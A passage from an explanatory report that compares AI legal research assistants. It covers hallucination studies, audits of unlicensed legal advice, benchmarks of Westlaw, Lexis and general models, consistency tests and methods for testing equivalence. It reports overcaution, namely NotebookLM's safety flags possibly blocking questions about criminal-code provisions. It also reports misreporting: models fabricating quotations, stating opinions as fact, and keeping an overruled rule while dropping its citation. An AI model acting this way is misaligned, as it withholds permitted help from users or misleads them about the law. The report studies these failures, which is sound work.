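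The models rarely invented facts or numbers, although several errors involved fabricated quotations. More often, they added interpretations that the documents did not support. For example, they would describe an article as written for a general audience when nothing in it indicated that. They also dropped attributions, presenting as fact the opinion on TikTok's dangers that a senator gave at a hearing. Hagar and colleagues rated half of the hallucinations as moderate, meaning false but plausible, and five as alarming. In one of the five, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited.

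Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's lower rate to its citations and conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. The evidence is weak. The difference between two faulty responses in 15 and six in 15 could easily be luck (p = 0.21 on Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts). The researchers also acknowledge that, because they tested whole products, they could not separate the effect of the model from that of each product's document handling. They describe their results as directional, not as precise error rates.

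The percentages don't carry over to questions about statutes. An enacted section has no speaker whose opinion a model could mistake for fact. But if a user uploaded an act with briefs or committee reports, a model might make the same error by presenting one side's argument as the law. The study also looked mainly for unsupported additions, whereas an answer about a statute often fails because it omits something. A reviewer looking for unsupported statements could easily approve the wrong answer about the spare bedroom, because section 12 does appear to require registration.

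The same files went through three different processes, and that point does carry over. The processes have since changed. In October 2025, for example, Google's *Chat in NotebookLM* announced a 1-million-token context window for all users and improved search.

None of the studies cited here uploaded the same statutes to several commercial assistants and scored the answers. The TikTok study comes closest, though a published test of this kind may exist.

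### What an assistant is willing to say

Two assistants can also use the same provisions accurately but differ in how willing they are to apply them to the user's case. Suppose a tenant asks both about an unreturned deposit, and both have the Texas rules. One explains that landlords have 30 days to return a deposit if the tenant has supplied a forwarding address, and suggests calling a legal aid office. The other asks whether the tenant supplied an address, concludes that the landlord is late, and drafts a letter demanding the money.

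In most US states, anyone may give general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a particular person's situation. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested how often models go beyond general information. They started with 65 court decisions about people accused of practicing law without a license in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. They turned each into a first-person account of the client's problem, followed by three requests for the kind of help the court had considered, such as drafting a document.

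The team gave these conversations to 23 models, three times with the user's location and three times without it, which produced 26,910 responses. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, classified 58.4% of the responses as giving legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1.

Both of those are open-weight models. The team also tested six proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but through developer interfaces instead of the companies' apps, so the results don't show how often people receive legal advice in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The labels are also imperfect. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, Qwen's agreement with two human annotators was about 0.6, compared with 0.78 between the annotators. A gap of 68 points is far too large for labeling errors to explain, but small gaps between models may not be meaningful.

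Models from the same company can differ greatly. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's top paid model when the team chose its models in July 2026, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, the default for free users, and did so more often in 60 of the 65 cases. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a statement of principles for its models, included instructions to avoid the impression of giving specific legal advice and to suggest asking a lawyer instead. Anthropic dropped these instructions in January 2026, between the releases of the two models. Escher and colleagues think the policy change contributed to the difference, but the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much.

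Models also differed in how often they referred people to a lawyer or another source of legal help, from 38.8% of responses for OpenAI's chat-latest to 96.0% for Google's small Gemma 2 2B. The rate fell between the first request and the second for 22 of the 23 models, so someone who asks a single question may see more caution than someone who keeps talking to the assistant.

Escher and colleagues did not supply any statutes, so their audit can't show what effect shared text would have. Shared text might narrow the gap between models if one gives less legal advice because it lacks the local rule. It probably wouldn't help if the model was trained or instructed to limit its advice, since a statute on landlords' deposit obligations doesn't govern what a chatbot may say about them. Uploading a statute could also make models give advice more often, because a state's statute reveals a location.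 When users gave their location, 21 of the 23 models gave legal advice more often, and the median increase across all the models was 4.4 points.

Greater willingness to advise does not indicate greater reliability. Four lawyers each reviewed ten of the conversations and found that the models often failed to ask for facts they needed. For instance, when homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several models suggested filing for bankruptcy. The foreclosure lawyer would first have asked about the homeowner's finances and whether a delay would do any good. Shared statutes might help with some such questions, because a provision can specify the fact that matters, as the Texas rule does with the forwarding address, but the assistant still has to ask for that fact.

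A product's rules can also block an answer because of the uploaded text. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions* (May 2026), NotebookLM may not answer if a source contains language about violence or sexuality that triggers a safety flag. A criminal code describes both, so NotebookLM might not answer a question about its assault provisions that another product answers in full from the same file.

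## Commercial legal research tools that search the same law

American lawyers have long done most of their legal research in Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, or Lexis, owned by LexisNexis. Both services hold the same codes, regulations and court decisions, but each adds its own material. Westlaw has headnotes, a subject index and KeyCite, which flags decisions that are no longer good law. Lexis has treatises, practice guides and Shepard's, a competitor to KeyCite. Their search engines also differ. Magesh and colleagues cite a 2018 study that found substantive differences between the results legal databases returned.

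### The 2024 tests

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three of the first AI assistants built on these databases. Lexis+ AI had access to the full LexisNexis library, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research searched Westlaw's cases, statutes, regulations and editorial notes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searched only about 90,000 practice documents written by the company's lawyers. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without document retrieval.

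The team registered its 202 questions publicly before running the test, so that it could not choose questions based on how the tools performed. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 concerned law that varied by place or had changed over time. Another 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

The researchers scored every response by hand as accurate, incomplete or a hallucination. Accurate responses were correct and cited valid sources. Incomplete responses declined to answer or gave no citations for their main points. Hallucinations contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

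| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, which follows from the others, changes how the tools compare. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often overall, but only because Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers, and almost half of those were wrong or misleading. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three commercial tools, but direct answers from Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

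Westlaw's rate is high partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and longer answers have more chances to include at least one false statement. The questions were deliberately hard, so these percentages don't measure how often the tools failed in everyday use.

### Similar law, different failures

Each tool listed the documents it had retrieved, though not the exact passages its model received. Magesh and colleagues compared these documents with the answers to suggest likely causes of the hallucinations. The table shows how often each cause contributed, and a single response could have several causes.

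| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply (wrong place, wrong court, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's errors mostly came from retrieving the wrong sources, while Westlaw's mostly came from misreading relevant ones. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule on mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined moral turpitude, a different concept. Westlaw's tool found a relevant decision about the online game Second Life but wrongly reported that the court had recognized players' intellectual property. The court had only described the game company's announcement that it would do so. Although both tools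 had access to much the same law, Lexis+ AI would have benefited more from a better search engine, and Westlaw's tool more from a better model.

Editorial notes may also have caused errors. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled decision without citing the decision. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written the answer, and left out any decision with a KeyCite red flag. If so, the flags, which are meant to protect readers from bad law, caused the software to drop the citation while the overruled rule stayed in the answer.

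The vendors had promised much more than this. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG in the Westlaw tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". The LexisNexis claim could be true only if it meant that every link leads to a real document. For example, Lexis+ AI reported that Missouri had made it a crime to sleep on state land without permission, and linked to a real decision in which the Missouri Supreme Court had struck that law down.

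Thomson Reuters refused the team access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after the first results were public. LexisNexis released a second version of its product after the tests, stating that "our promise is not perfection".

### What has changed since

The products of 2024 have since changed. Lexis+ AI is now Lexis+ with Protégé, according to LexisNexis' *Lexis+ with Protégé*. LexisNexis has also let users choose the model, and the options when it announced the feature included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The Legal Wire's *What’s behind the Lexis+ with Protégé expansion* (2026) describes an October 2026 update that made legal content, court dockets, a firm's own documents and verification available from a single prompt box.

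In May 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that it had rebuilt the next version of CoCounsel Legal, its assistant for lawyers, on Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. CoCounsel plans its own searches and works from Westlaw and Practical Law content. Two competing products can therefore now use technology from the same AI company. A single product's answers can also vary with the model the user picks.

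### Unemployment law in 50 states

A more recent test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, concentrates on statutes. It compared STARA (the Statutory Research Assistant), which members of the research team had helped build, with the tools Westlaw and Lexis sell for surveying the law of all 50 states. The questions came from LaborBench, a set on state unemployment insurance that two of the four team members, Hariri and Ho, had drawn from a US Department of Labor report.

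STARA first splits the code into provisions and records where each one sits in the hierarchy. It then attaches the text a reader would need to understand each provision, including definitions, cross-referenced sections and the parent provision. An optional keyword filter removes clearly off-topic material. Finally, a language model classifies each remaining provision as relevant or not.

Unlike ordinary RAG, STARA does not keep only the top few passages. In the Texas deposit example, a system like this should link the 30-day rule to its forwarding-address exception before anyone asks a question. But STARA takes about 3.3 hours to run one question across 50 states, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once, while both vendors advertise surveys within minutes.

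The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions of 40 types, such as whether a given state lets people start a business while drawing unemployment benefits. The table uses the same precision, recall and F1 measures as Hariri and Ho's earlier study.

| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 81% |
| Best standard RAG system from the earlier study | 66% | 57% | 81% | 67% |
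| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 41% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 64% |
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |

The two commercial tools are only six points apart on accuracy, but they made opposite errors. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to almost every question, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the cases where the correct answer was "yes". On F1, which combines precision and recall, both scored lower than a program that always answers "yes".

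One question was which states have an alternative way to calculate eligibility for workers who earned too little in the usual period. The Department of Labor listed 38 states. Westlaw AI named 49, including 37 of the 38, and Lexis+ AI named 19, including 15 of the 38. A lawyer using Westlaw AI's list would have to check 12 extra states, while a lawyer using Lexis+ AI's list would not know that 23 were missing.

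Many of Westlaw's false positives cited real provisions on a related subject. Asked whether a state may deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, the tool cited laws on deductions for child support, or on recovering overpaid unemployment benefits. For Alaska, it cited provisions on food stamps and child support, but neither allowed the deduction. Related provisions like these, which don't answer the question, also make models answer when they should abstain.

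The comparison was uneven. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per query, so the team had to cut most of the context that usually accompanied each question. STARA also had keyword filters that the team wrote for each batch of questions. Lexis+ AI changed half of its answers to 24 questions about excluded workers when the team searched three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw AI answered "yes" to all 24 both times and was wrong on seven. The main results come from the 50-state setting, so they probably understate Lexis+ AI's accuracy on narrower searches.

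Neither vendor discloses which statutes its tool searches or how it searches them, so the study could not determine whether a missed provision was absent from the database or present but not retrieved.

### Mistakes in the government's own survey

STARA gave 181 "yes" answers that the Department of Labor's report contradicted. The researchers checked the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of these cases, where the department's lawyers had missed the provisions.

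In California's case, for example, the report listed financial hardship as the only ground for waiving repayment of overpaid benefits. But section 1375 of the Unemployment Insurance Code also allows a waiver when the recipient was not at fault and repayment would be unfair, or when the employer induced the overpayment. Michigan had the most omissions, with nine in 31 questions. States word the same idea differently and often put it in a definition or cross-reference, where a keyword search can easily miss it.

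Of the other 46 answers, two cited the wrong state's law and 44 contained reasoning errors. In many of the 44, STARA treated a rule as current when it had expired but was still printed in the code. One example was a Michigan formula for benefit years that began before October 2000.

Correcting the omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. That figure isn't comparable with the 58% and 64% for the commercial tools, because the team rechecked all of STARA's apparent false positives but only a sample of the others'. On the three question types where the team checked every tool, STARA had found seven valid provisions missing from the report, Westlaw AI five and Lexis+ AI three. If those proportions held for all 135 omissions, the corrections would raise Westlaw AI's accuracy by three or four points and lower Lexis+ AI's by about one. Lexis+ AI's accuracy would fall because it had given the same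 mistaken "no" as the department more often than it had found the missing provision.

The uncorrected comparison is fairer because it scored every system against the same answers. STARA's 19-point lead over Lexis+ AI is large, and better handling of statutory structure plausibly explains much of it. But STARA was not tested with individual features switched off, so the results don't show how much of the lead came from attaching definitions and cross-references and how much from reading far more text or using tailored filters.

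### Three legal products and ChatGPT

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), published five months earlier, seems to suggest the opposite. Three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, scored almost the same as ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law. The legal products were 78% to 81% accurate, and ChatGPT was 80% accurate. Their overall scores, which also counted citations and presentation, ranged from 74% to 78%. Lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

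No product was included in both tests, so the two results don't contradict each other. The companies in the Vals test also volunteered, and each could withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. Vendors are more likely to withdraw products that score poorly, which would make the remaining scores look closer together.

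The questions differed too. LaborBench consists entirely of the cells of a 50-state table, while the Vals set had only one 50-state question, which asked how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. Every participant struggled with it. On the 14 Vals questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT's did not drop. Most of the Vals questions were therefore of the easier, single-jurisdiction kind. Vals also told each product where to look, with instructions such as "Search California primary law to answer this question", which removed a common source of error.

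Scoring also pulled the results closer together. Answers to LaborBench questions are either right or wrong, but here evaluators gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer that reached the right conclusion with minor errors or omissions got two. Suppose one product answers 60 of 100 questions perfectly and another 45, and both make minor errors on the rest. The first would score 87% and the second 82%, a gap of five points despite a difference of 15 perfect answers.

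The legal products and ChatGPT differed more clearly on citations in the Vals test. The legal products averaged six points more than ChatGPT on authoritativeness, which measures whether an answer cites relevant and valid sources. On the hospital question, ChatGPT named the two states whose laws were still in force but cited only an article about the topic, so a lawyer would have had to find both statutes before relying on the answer. ChatGPT was ahead on citations only for questions about very recent developments, where its access to the open web helped.

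A high authority score does not guarantee that the cited law is current. The guidance to evaluators allowed two points out of three for citing law that the legislature had since amended or replaced.

### Thirteen models with the same search tools

Vals AI's next benchmark, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 models instead of products, using 413 research questions written by practicing attorneys. Every model ran as an agent with the same tools and up to three hours per question. It could search the web, open pages, query the documents it had saved and search the free database CourtListener. The CourtListener search covered only court opinions, so the agents had to find statutes on the open web.

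All the agents could therefore access the same law, but each one chose what to search for and what to read. A response passed only if it met every criterion on the attorneys' list, which averaged nine items, and all its citations led to the claimed source. The team also calculated partial credit and ran each model once without tools. The table shows results for eight of the 13 models, in percent.

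| Model | Passed, with tools | Partial credit, with tools | Passed, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 | 85.4 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 83.4 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5 | 85.6 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.2 | 82.7 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8 | 83.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2 | 80.9 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5 | 75.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6 | 68.0 | 2.2 |
| *Gap, best to worst of 13* | *30* | *18* | *7* |

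The scoring rule greatly affected the gap between the models. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by less than three points when answers could earn partial credit, but by 17 points when only complete answers counted.

Whether the shared tools made the models more alike also depends on the scoring rule. The gap in pass rates grew from 7 points without tools to 30 with them, partly because hardly any answers passed without tools. The gap in partial-credit scores shrank slightly, from 20 points to 18. Access to the same sources raised every model's score a great deal, but the stronger models produced most of the additional complete answers.

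Models with nearly the same pass rate often passed different questions. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were 0.4 points apart, yet on 104 of the 413 questions one passed and the other failed. A firm that switched between them would see almost no change in the average, but about a quarter of its answers would change from complete to incomplete or the reverse. Only two of the 12 differences between models next to each other in the ranking were statistically significant, so the exact order means little.

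One question was whether a Virginia company could stop paying the firm that had leased it two refrigerated trailers. Both trailers had broken down, and the manufacturer had agreed to repair them but then gone bankrupt. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.3 had the same tools, and all three failed for different reasons. Claude cited eight valid authorities but missed one of the 12 criteria. Kimi made 174 tool calls and met all 12 criteria, but cited no authority. Grok never searched CourtListener and earned 76% of the available credit.

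Making more searches did not help in general. Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and Claude Opus 4.8 only 29.

Subject matter had a large effect on pass rates. The average across models was 44.2% in health law and 32.2% in administrative law, but 14.9% in family law, where the best model reached only 24.4%. A comparison of two assistants in one field may therefore be weak evidence of how they compare in another.

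Questions that required the agent to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of two states, had a pass rate of 20.4%, compared with 29.9% for the rest. Every model did worse on them. These questions did not have longer lists of criteria, and the gap remained after Drozdov and colleagues adjusted for the number of criteria and sources. Like the state surveys and the multi-jurisdiction questions in the Vals report, they require combining texts, not just finding one.

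GPT-5.4 did the grading. In a trial on 341 criteria, it agreed with the majority of three attorneys 87% of the time, slightly more often than the attorneys agreed with one another. The models date from February to June 2026, and newer ones would probably pass more often.

### Legal databases inside general assistants

Since spring 2026, vendors have been connecting legal databases to general assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, mostly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets an assistant call outside databases and software. Two MCP connections that work very differently became available in Claude on the same day in May, according to LawSites' *Two Legal Research Providers Launch MCP Integrations with Claude* (2026).

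Through its connection to CourtListener, Claude can search millions of court decisions and federal court filings, read them and write its own answer. The Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers basic access for free. In September, Dahlberg (2026) announced the same connection for ChatGPT in *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*, so both assistants can now search the same database. Dahlberg also noted that the connection works with any assistant that supports MCP.

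Two assistants connected to CourtListener have access to the same documents there, but they can still run different searches, read different passages and follow different instructions. The models in Legal Research Bench also shared CourtListener, and their pass rates ranged from 13% to 43%. An assistant with this connection can also use other sources. When LawSites asked Claude about a copyright case, the answer came partly from CourtListener and partly from other websites. CourtListener contains court records, so two connected assistants could still take a statute from different websites, in different versions.

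Thomson Reuters' *CoCounsel Legal MCP connector* describes a single tool, "Ask CoCounsel", through which Claude passes a legal request to CoCounsel. CoCounsel does the research and sends back the finished work. The company chose this design so that Claude would not second-guess CoCounsel's choices. Comparing Claude using this connection with CoCounsel itself would largely test the same product twice.

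A file attached to the chat with Claude's paperclip button does not reach CoCounsel, which needs a separate upload. A lawyer who attached a lease this way and asked for advice could get an answer from CoCounsel that did not take the lease into account. The connection between Claude and CoCounsel was still a pilot in November 2026 and required a CoCounsel subscription. Its terms forbid using Thomson Reuters content with another professional AI tool, which would seem to prevent a subscriber from pasting Westlaw passages into a rival tool to compare the two on identical text.

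Ambrogi (2026) reports in *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* that OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 for legal work in September, with 26 plugins from legal technology companies, including Thomson Reuters. In October, Lexology connected its regulatory information service to Claude (Lexology, 2026).

LexisNexis has been more reluctant. *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* (Dickason, 2026) describes how the company compared general models alone, the same models connected to LexisNexis content, and its own product. Dickason, the company's chief technology officer, says a connection fails its test if the model adds interpretations, neighbouring statutes or citations that LexisNexis did not supply, because users might think the whole answer came from LexisNexis. It also fails if repeating a question produces meaningfully different answers. He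 gives no figures, and LexisNexis has an interest in keeping customers on its own product.

The concern about attribution is reasonable and fits what LawSites saw when Claude mixed sources. But a rule against adding statutes could reject a better answer. Suppose the connection returned only the Texas 30-day rule, and the model added the forwarding-address exception from memory. The answer would fail LexisNexis's test, even though a tenant who had never sent an address would need to know about that exception.

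## How to test whether two assistants are comparable

Whether two assistants are comparable depends on what the tester measures, and a pair can match on one measure while differing widely on another.

| Sense of "comparable" | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Equal average accuracy | Difference between the two shares of correct answers |
| Agreement question by question | Share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong |
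| Equal groundedness | Difference between the shares of answers that the supplied passages fully support |
| Equal rates of harmful error | Difference between the shares of answers that could cost the user money, a right or a deadline |

### Two scores of 90%

Suppose assistants A and B answer the same 100 questions, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 80 | 10 |
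| A wrong | 10 | 0 |

Both assistants score 90%, but on 20 questions one is right and the other wrong. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash show a similar pattern on Legal Research Bench. This is not unusual, because two assistants that erred independently at this rate would disagree on 18 questions in 100 on average (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

Both assistants would still score 90% if they had missed the same ten questions. Which questions each one misses matters to anyone who uses one assistant to check the other. Comparing their answers in the table exposes every error, but it would expose none if both had given the same ten wrong answers.

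Equal accuracy can also hide different kinds of failure. Chae and colleagues, who built the Korean fire-safety test, also made 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each require two linked provisions. With both provisions in the prompt, Qwen3-32B was right 86.1% of the time and GPT-4o 85.2%. But Qwen3-32B was wrong on 9.5% of the questions and GPT-4o on only 1.3%, because GPT-4o declined more often. The researchers then withheld the second provision, so that declining was the only right response. GPT-4o declined 72.1% of the time and Qwen3-32B 54.4%. (GPT-4o had generated the questions, which may have helped it.)

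### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

The exact McNemar test gives A and B a p-value of 1, because each was right alone ten times. A large p-value means only that the data fail to show a difference, not that the assistants are equivalent. A small test will usually fail to show a difference, so a vendor could show "no significant difference" from a rival by asking very few questions. With five questions, the test can't reach significance even if A gets all five right and B gets all five wrong.

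An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is small. Before the test, the tester sets a *margin*, the largest difference in accuracy that would not matter in use. If *b* is the number of questions that only A got right, *c* the number that only B got right and *n* the total, then

difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

90% confidence interval = difference ± 1.645 × standard error

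The tester concludes that the assistants are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5% each, one for whether A is worse than B by at least the margin and one for the reverse.

The difference between A and B is zero, with a standard error of 4.5 points, so the interval runs from −7.4 to +7.4 points. They therefore fail an equivalence test with a margin of five points. They would pass with a margin of ten points, but that margin would also allow one assistant to make twice as many errors as the other. If two assistants are equally accurate and disagree on a fifth of all questions, a tester needs nearly 700 questions for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five points. The tester needs far fewer if the assistants seldom disagree.

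### What a perfect score allows

The formula fails when two assistants never disagree, because the interval then has no width. This happened with the seven models that got all 98 questions right in the test by Hu and colleagues. The *rule of three* covers such cases. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A model with a true error rate of *r* gets all *n* questions right with probability (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a rate of 3% and 100 questions, that is 0.048, which is just under 5%, so a perfect score rules out higher error rates at 95% confidence.

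A perfect score on 100 questions is therefore compatible with an error rate of 3%, or about one wrong answer in 33. For a tenants' advice service that handles 10,000 questions a year, that would mean 300 wrong answers. A two-sided interval is slightly more cautious and puts the limit at nearly 4%. Lowering the limit for harmful errors to 1% takes about 300 questions with no harmful errors.

The rule also applies to disagreements. If two assistants never differ in correctness on 100 questions, they could still differ on up to 3% of all such questions, so their accuracies are at most about three points apart, which is within a five-point margin. This limit holds only for questions like those in the test, and asking the same 100 questions three times does not count as 300 trials.

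### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question is also useful because an assistant may contradict itself. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, January 2025) provides the best-known evidence in law. The researchers took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. A model reduced each decision to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names. The researchers then asked each tested model 20 times per question which party should win. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of words, to zero for every model except o1. They counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named a different party.

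| Model | Questions with unstable answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 of 500 (10.6%) |
| o1 | 14 of 50 (28%) |
| GPT-4o | 215 of 500 (43.0%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 of 500 (50.4%) |

A legal expert read pairs of opposing answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had just weighed the arguments differently. Judges had split on all these cases, so the rates of opposing answers don't carry over to routine questions. The models tested are also long out of date.

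The results include a real example like A and B. GPT-4o and Claude picked the party that had won in court at almost the same rate, 54% and 53%, but they chose different parties 21% of the time. Some of those disagreements must have come from GPT-4o's own inconsistency. A tester who runs each assistant once can't separate such inconsistency from differences between the assistants, so it helps to measure how often each assistant disagrees with itself.

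Later results vary with the task. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) summarises a study that ran each task 1,000 times on four OpenAI and Anthropic models. The models were consistent 97% to 100% of the time on multiple-choice questions of legal knowledge, 17% to 61% when applying the law to complex facts, and less than 26% on complex research tasks. The study used a strict standard, counting answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched. Its 12,000 runs also imply that it used very few different tasks. By contrast, *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law in every run of an experiment that varied the court, the place of an accident and the parties' appeal to sympathy.

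In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether a contract supports, contradicts or does not mention a given statement, such as that the recipient may copy confidential information. One model, Jev, picks from fixed options, and the other three are ordinary language models. The researchers chose one statement for each of 30 contracts and asked about it 12 times in identical form and 12 times in four formats, which differed in the other statements shown and the number and order of answers requested. They interleaved the two sets of requests.

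| Model | Same answer all 12 times: identical requests | Same answer all 12 times: varied requests | Right all 12 times: identical requests | Right all 12 times: varied requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Jev | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

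Three of the four models rarely changed their answers when the same request was repeated. Changing the format altered Claude Sonnet 5's answers much more than repetition did, even though its average accuracy rose slightly, from 82.5% to 85.3%. Thirty questions are too few to rank the models, and contract questions are easier than split appeals, so the table doesn't prove that models have become more consistent since 2025.

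An assistant can also repeat a wrong answer consistently, so a user who gets the same reply twice has learned little about whether it is right. On 93 further contracts, Jev gave the same answer all 12 times for 84 statements, and 17 of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 76 statements, and six of those answers were wrong.

An assistant's citations may vary more between runs than its conclusions. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted legal references from the same 50 judgments twice, with the temperature at zero. The two runs agreed with an F1 score of only 73%, about the same as the model's agreement with human annotators.

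### When the product changes during the test

Some variation comes from the computers that run the model. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that servers may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding and occasionally the answer. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), the scores of a DeepSeek model served by ten hosting companies varied about twice as much between runs as those of a model served almost entirely by one. The comparison included only three models, so the hosts may not be the cause.

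A commercial assistant can also change permanently between two runs. The vendor may replace the model, adjust the search, rewrite the standing instructions or load an amended statute without announcing it. Even researchers who call a model directly can lose track of its version. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used "jev-latest", which refers to the newest version, and did not record which version answered in the main runs. A separate check that day found the same version in all 2,250 requests, but users of a finished product seldom have a record of the version.

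If a tester runs assistant A in March and assistant B in June, an update in between could explain any gap in their results. A safer test alternates the assistants over the same few days, then repeats some of the first questions at the end. If an assistant's repeated answers differ from its first ones by more than its answers vary in back-to-back runs, the product has probably changed.

### Who marks the answers, and against what

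A reference answer can be out of date or incomplete, like the US Department of Labor's survey of unemployment laws, and such errors penalise whichever assistant is better informed. A brief reference answer could also lead an AI judge to mark down an assistant for being thorough. Chae and colleagues had GPT-4o grade its own answers to questions from the petition portal, using the fire officials' replies as the reference. Human raters accepted 72% of the answers, but GPT-4o accepted only 62%, tending to reject those that gave more detail than a short official reply.

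Qualified people also disagree. *GPBam* cites research in which many markers graded the same German law exam answers. The lowest and highest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners marked the same 15 essays using the same official rules and model answers. Their agreement was 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All of the excess disagreement came from one question, about a company director's authority. Some candidates reached the right conclusion but cited only the general rule in section 1023, omitting the good-faith exception in section 1023/1 that decided the case. The rules don't specify a mark for such answers, and two examiners gave them 6 to 8 out of ten while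 the third gave them 1 or 2.

Of 26 model judges, 22 gave marks close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's marks. Three leading models reached an alpha of 0.77, but only because they took the same side in a real disagreement. The sample was only fifteen essays, but the examiners disagreed about how much a missing citation should count against a correct result, and marking correctness and support separately would probably have resolved much of this.

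Other legal tests also suggest that model judges can agree with one another without agreeing with humans. On *Magis-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks for Brazilian magistrates, four model judges ranked models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 out of 1. But *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), on human rights cases, found that model judges agreed with one another far more than human annotators did, while following a different pattern from the humans'. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers who scored answers to 50 questions ranked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini first and Gemini 2.0 Flash second, whereas the model judge ranked Gemini first.

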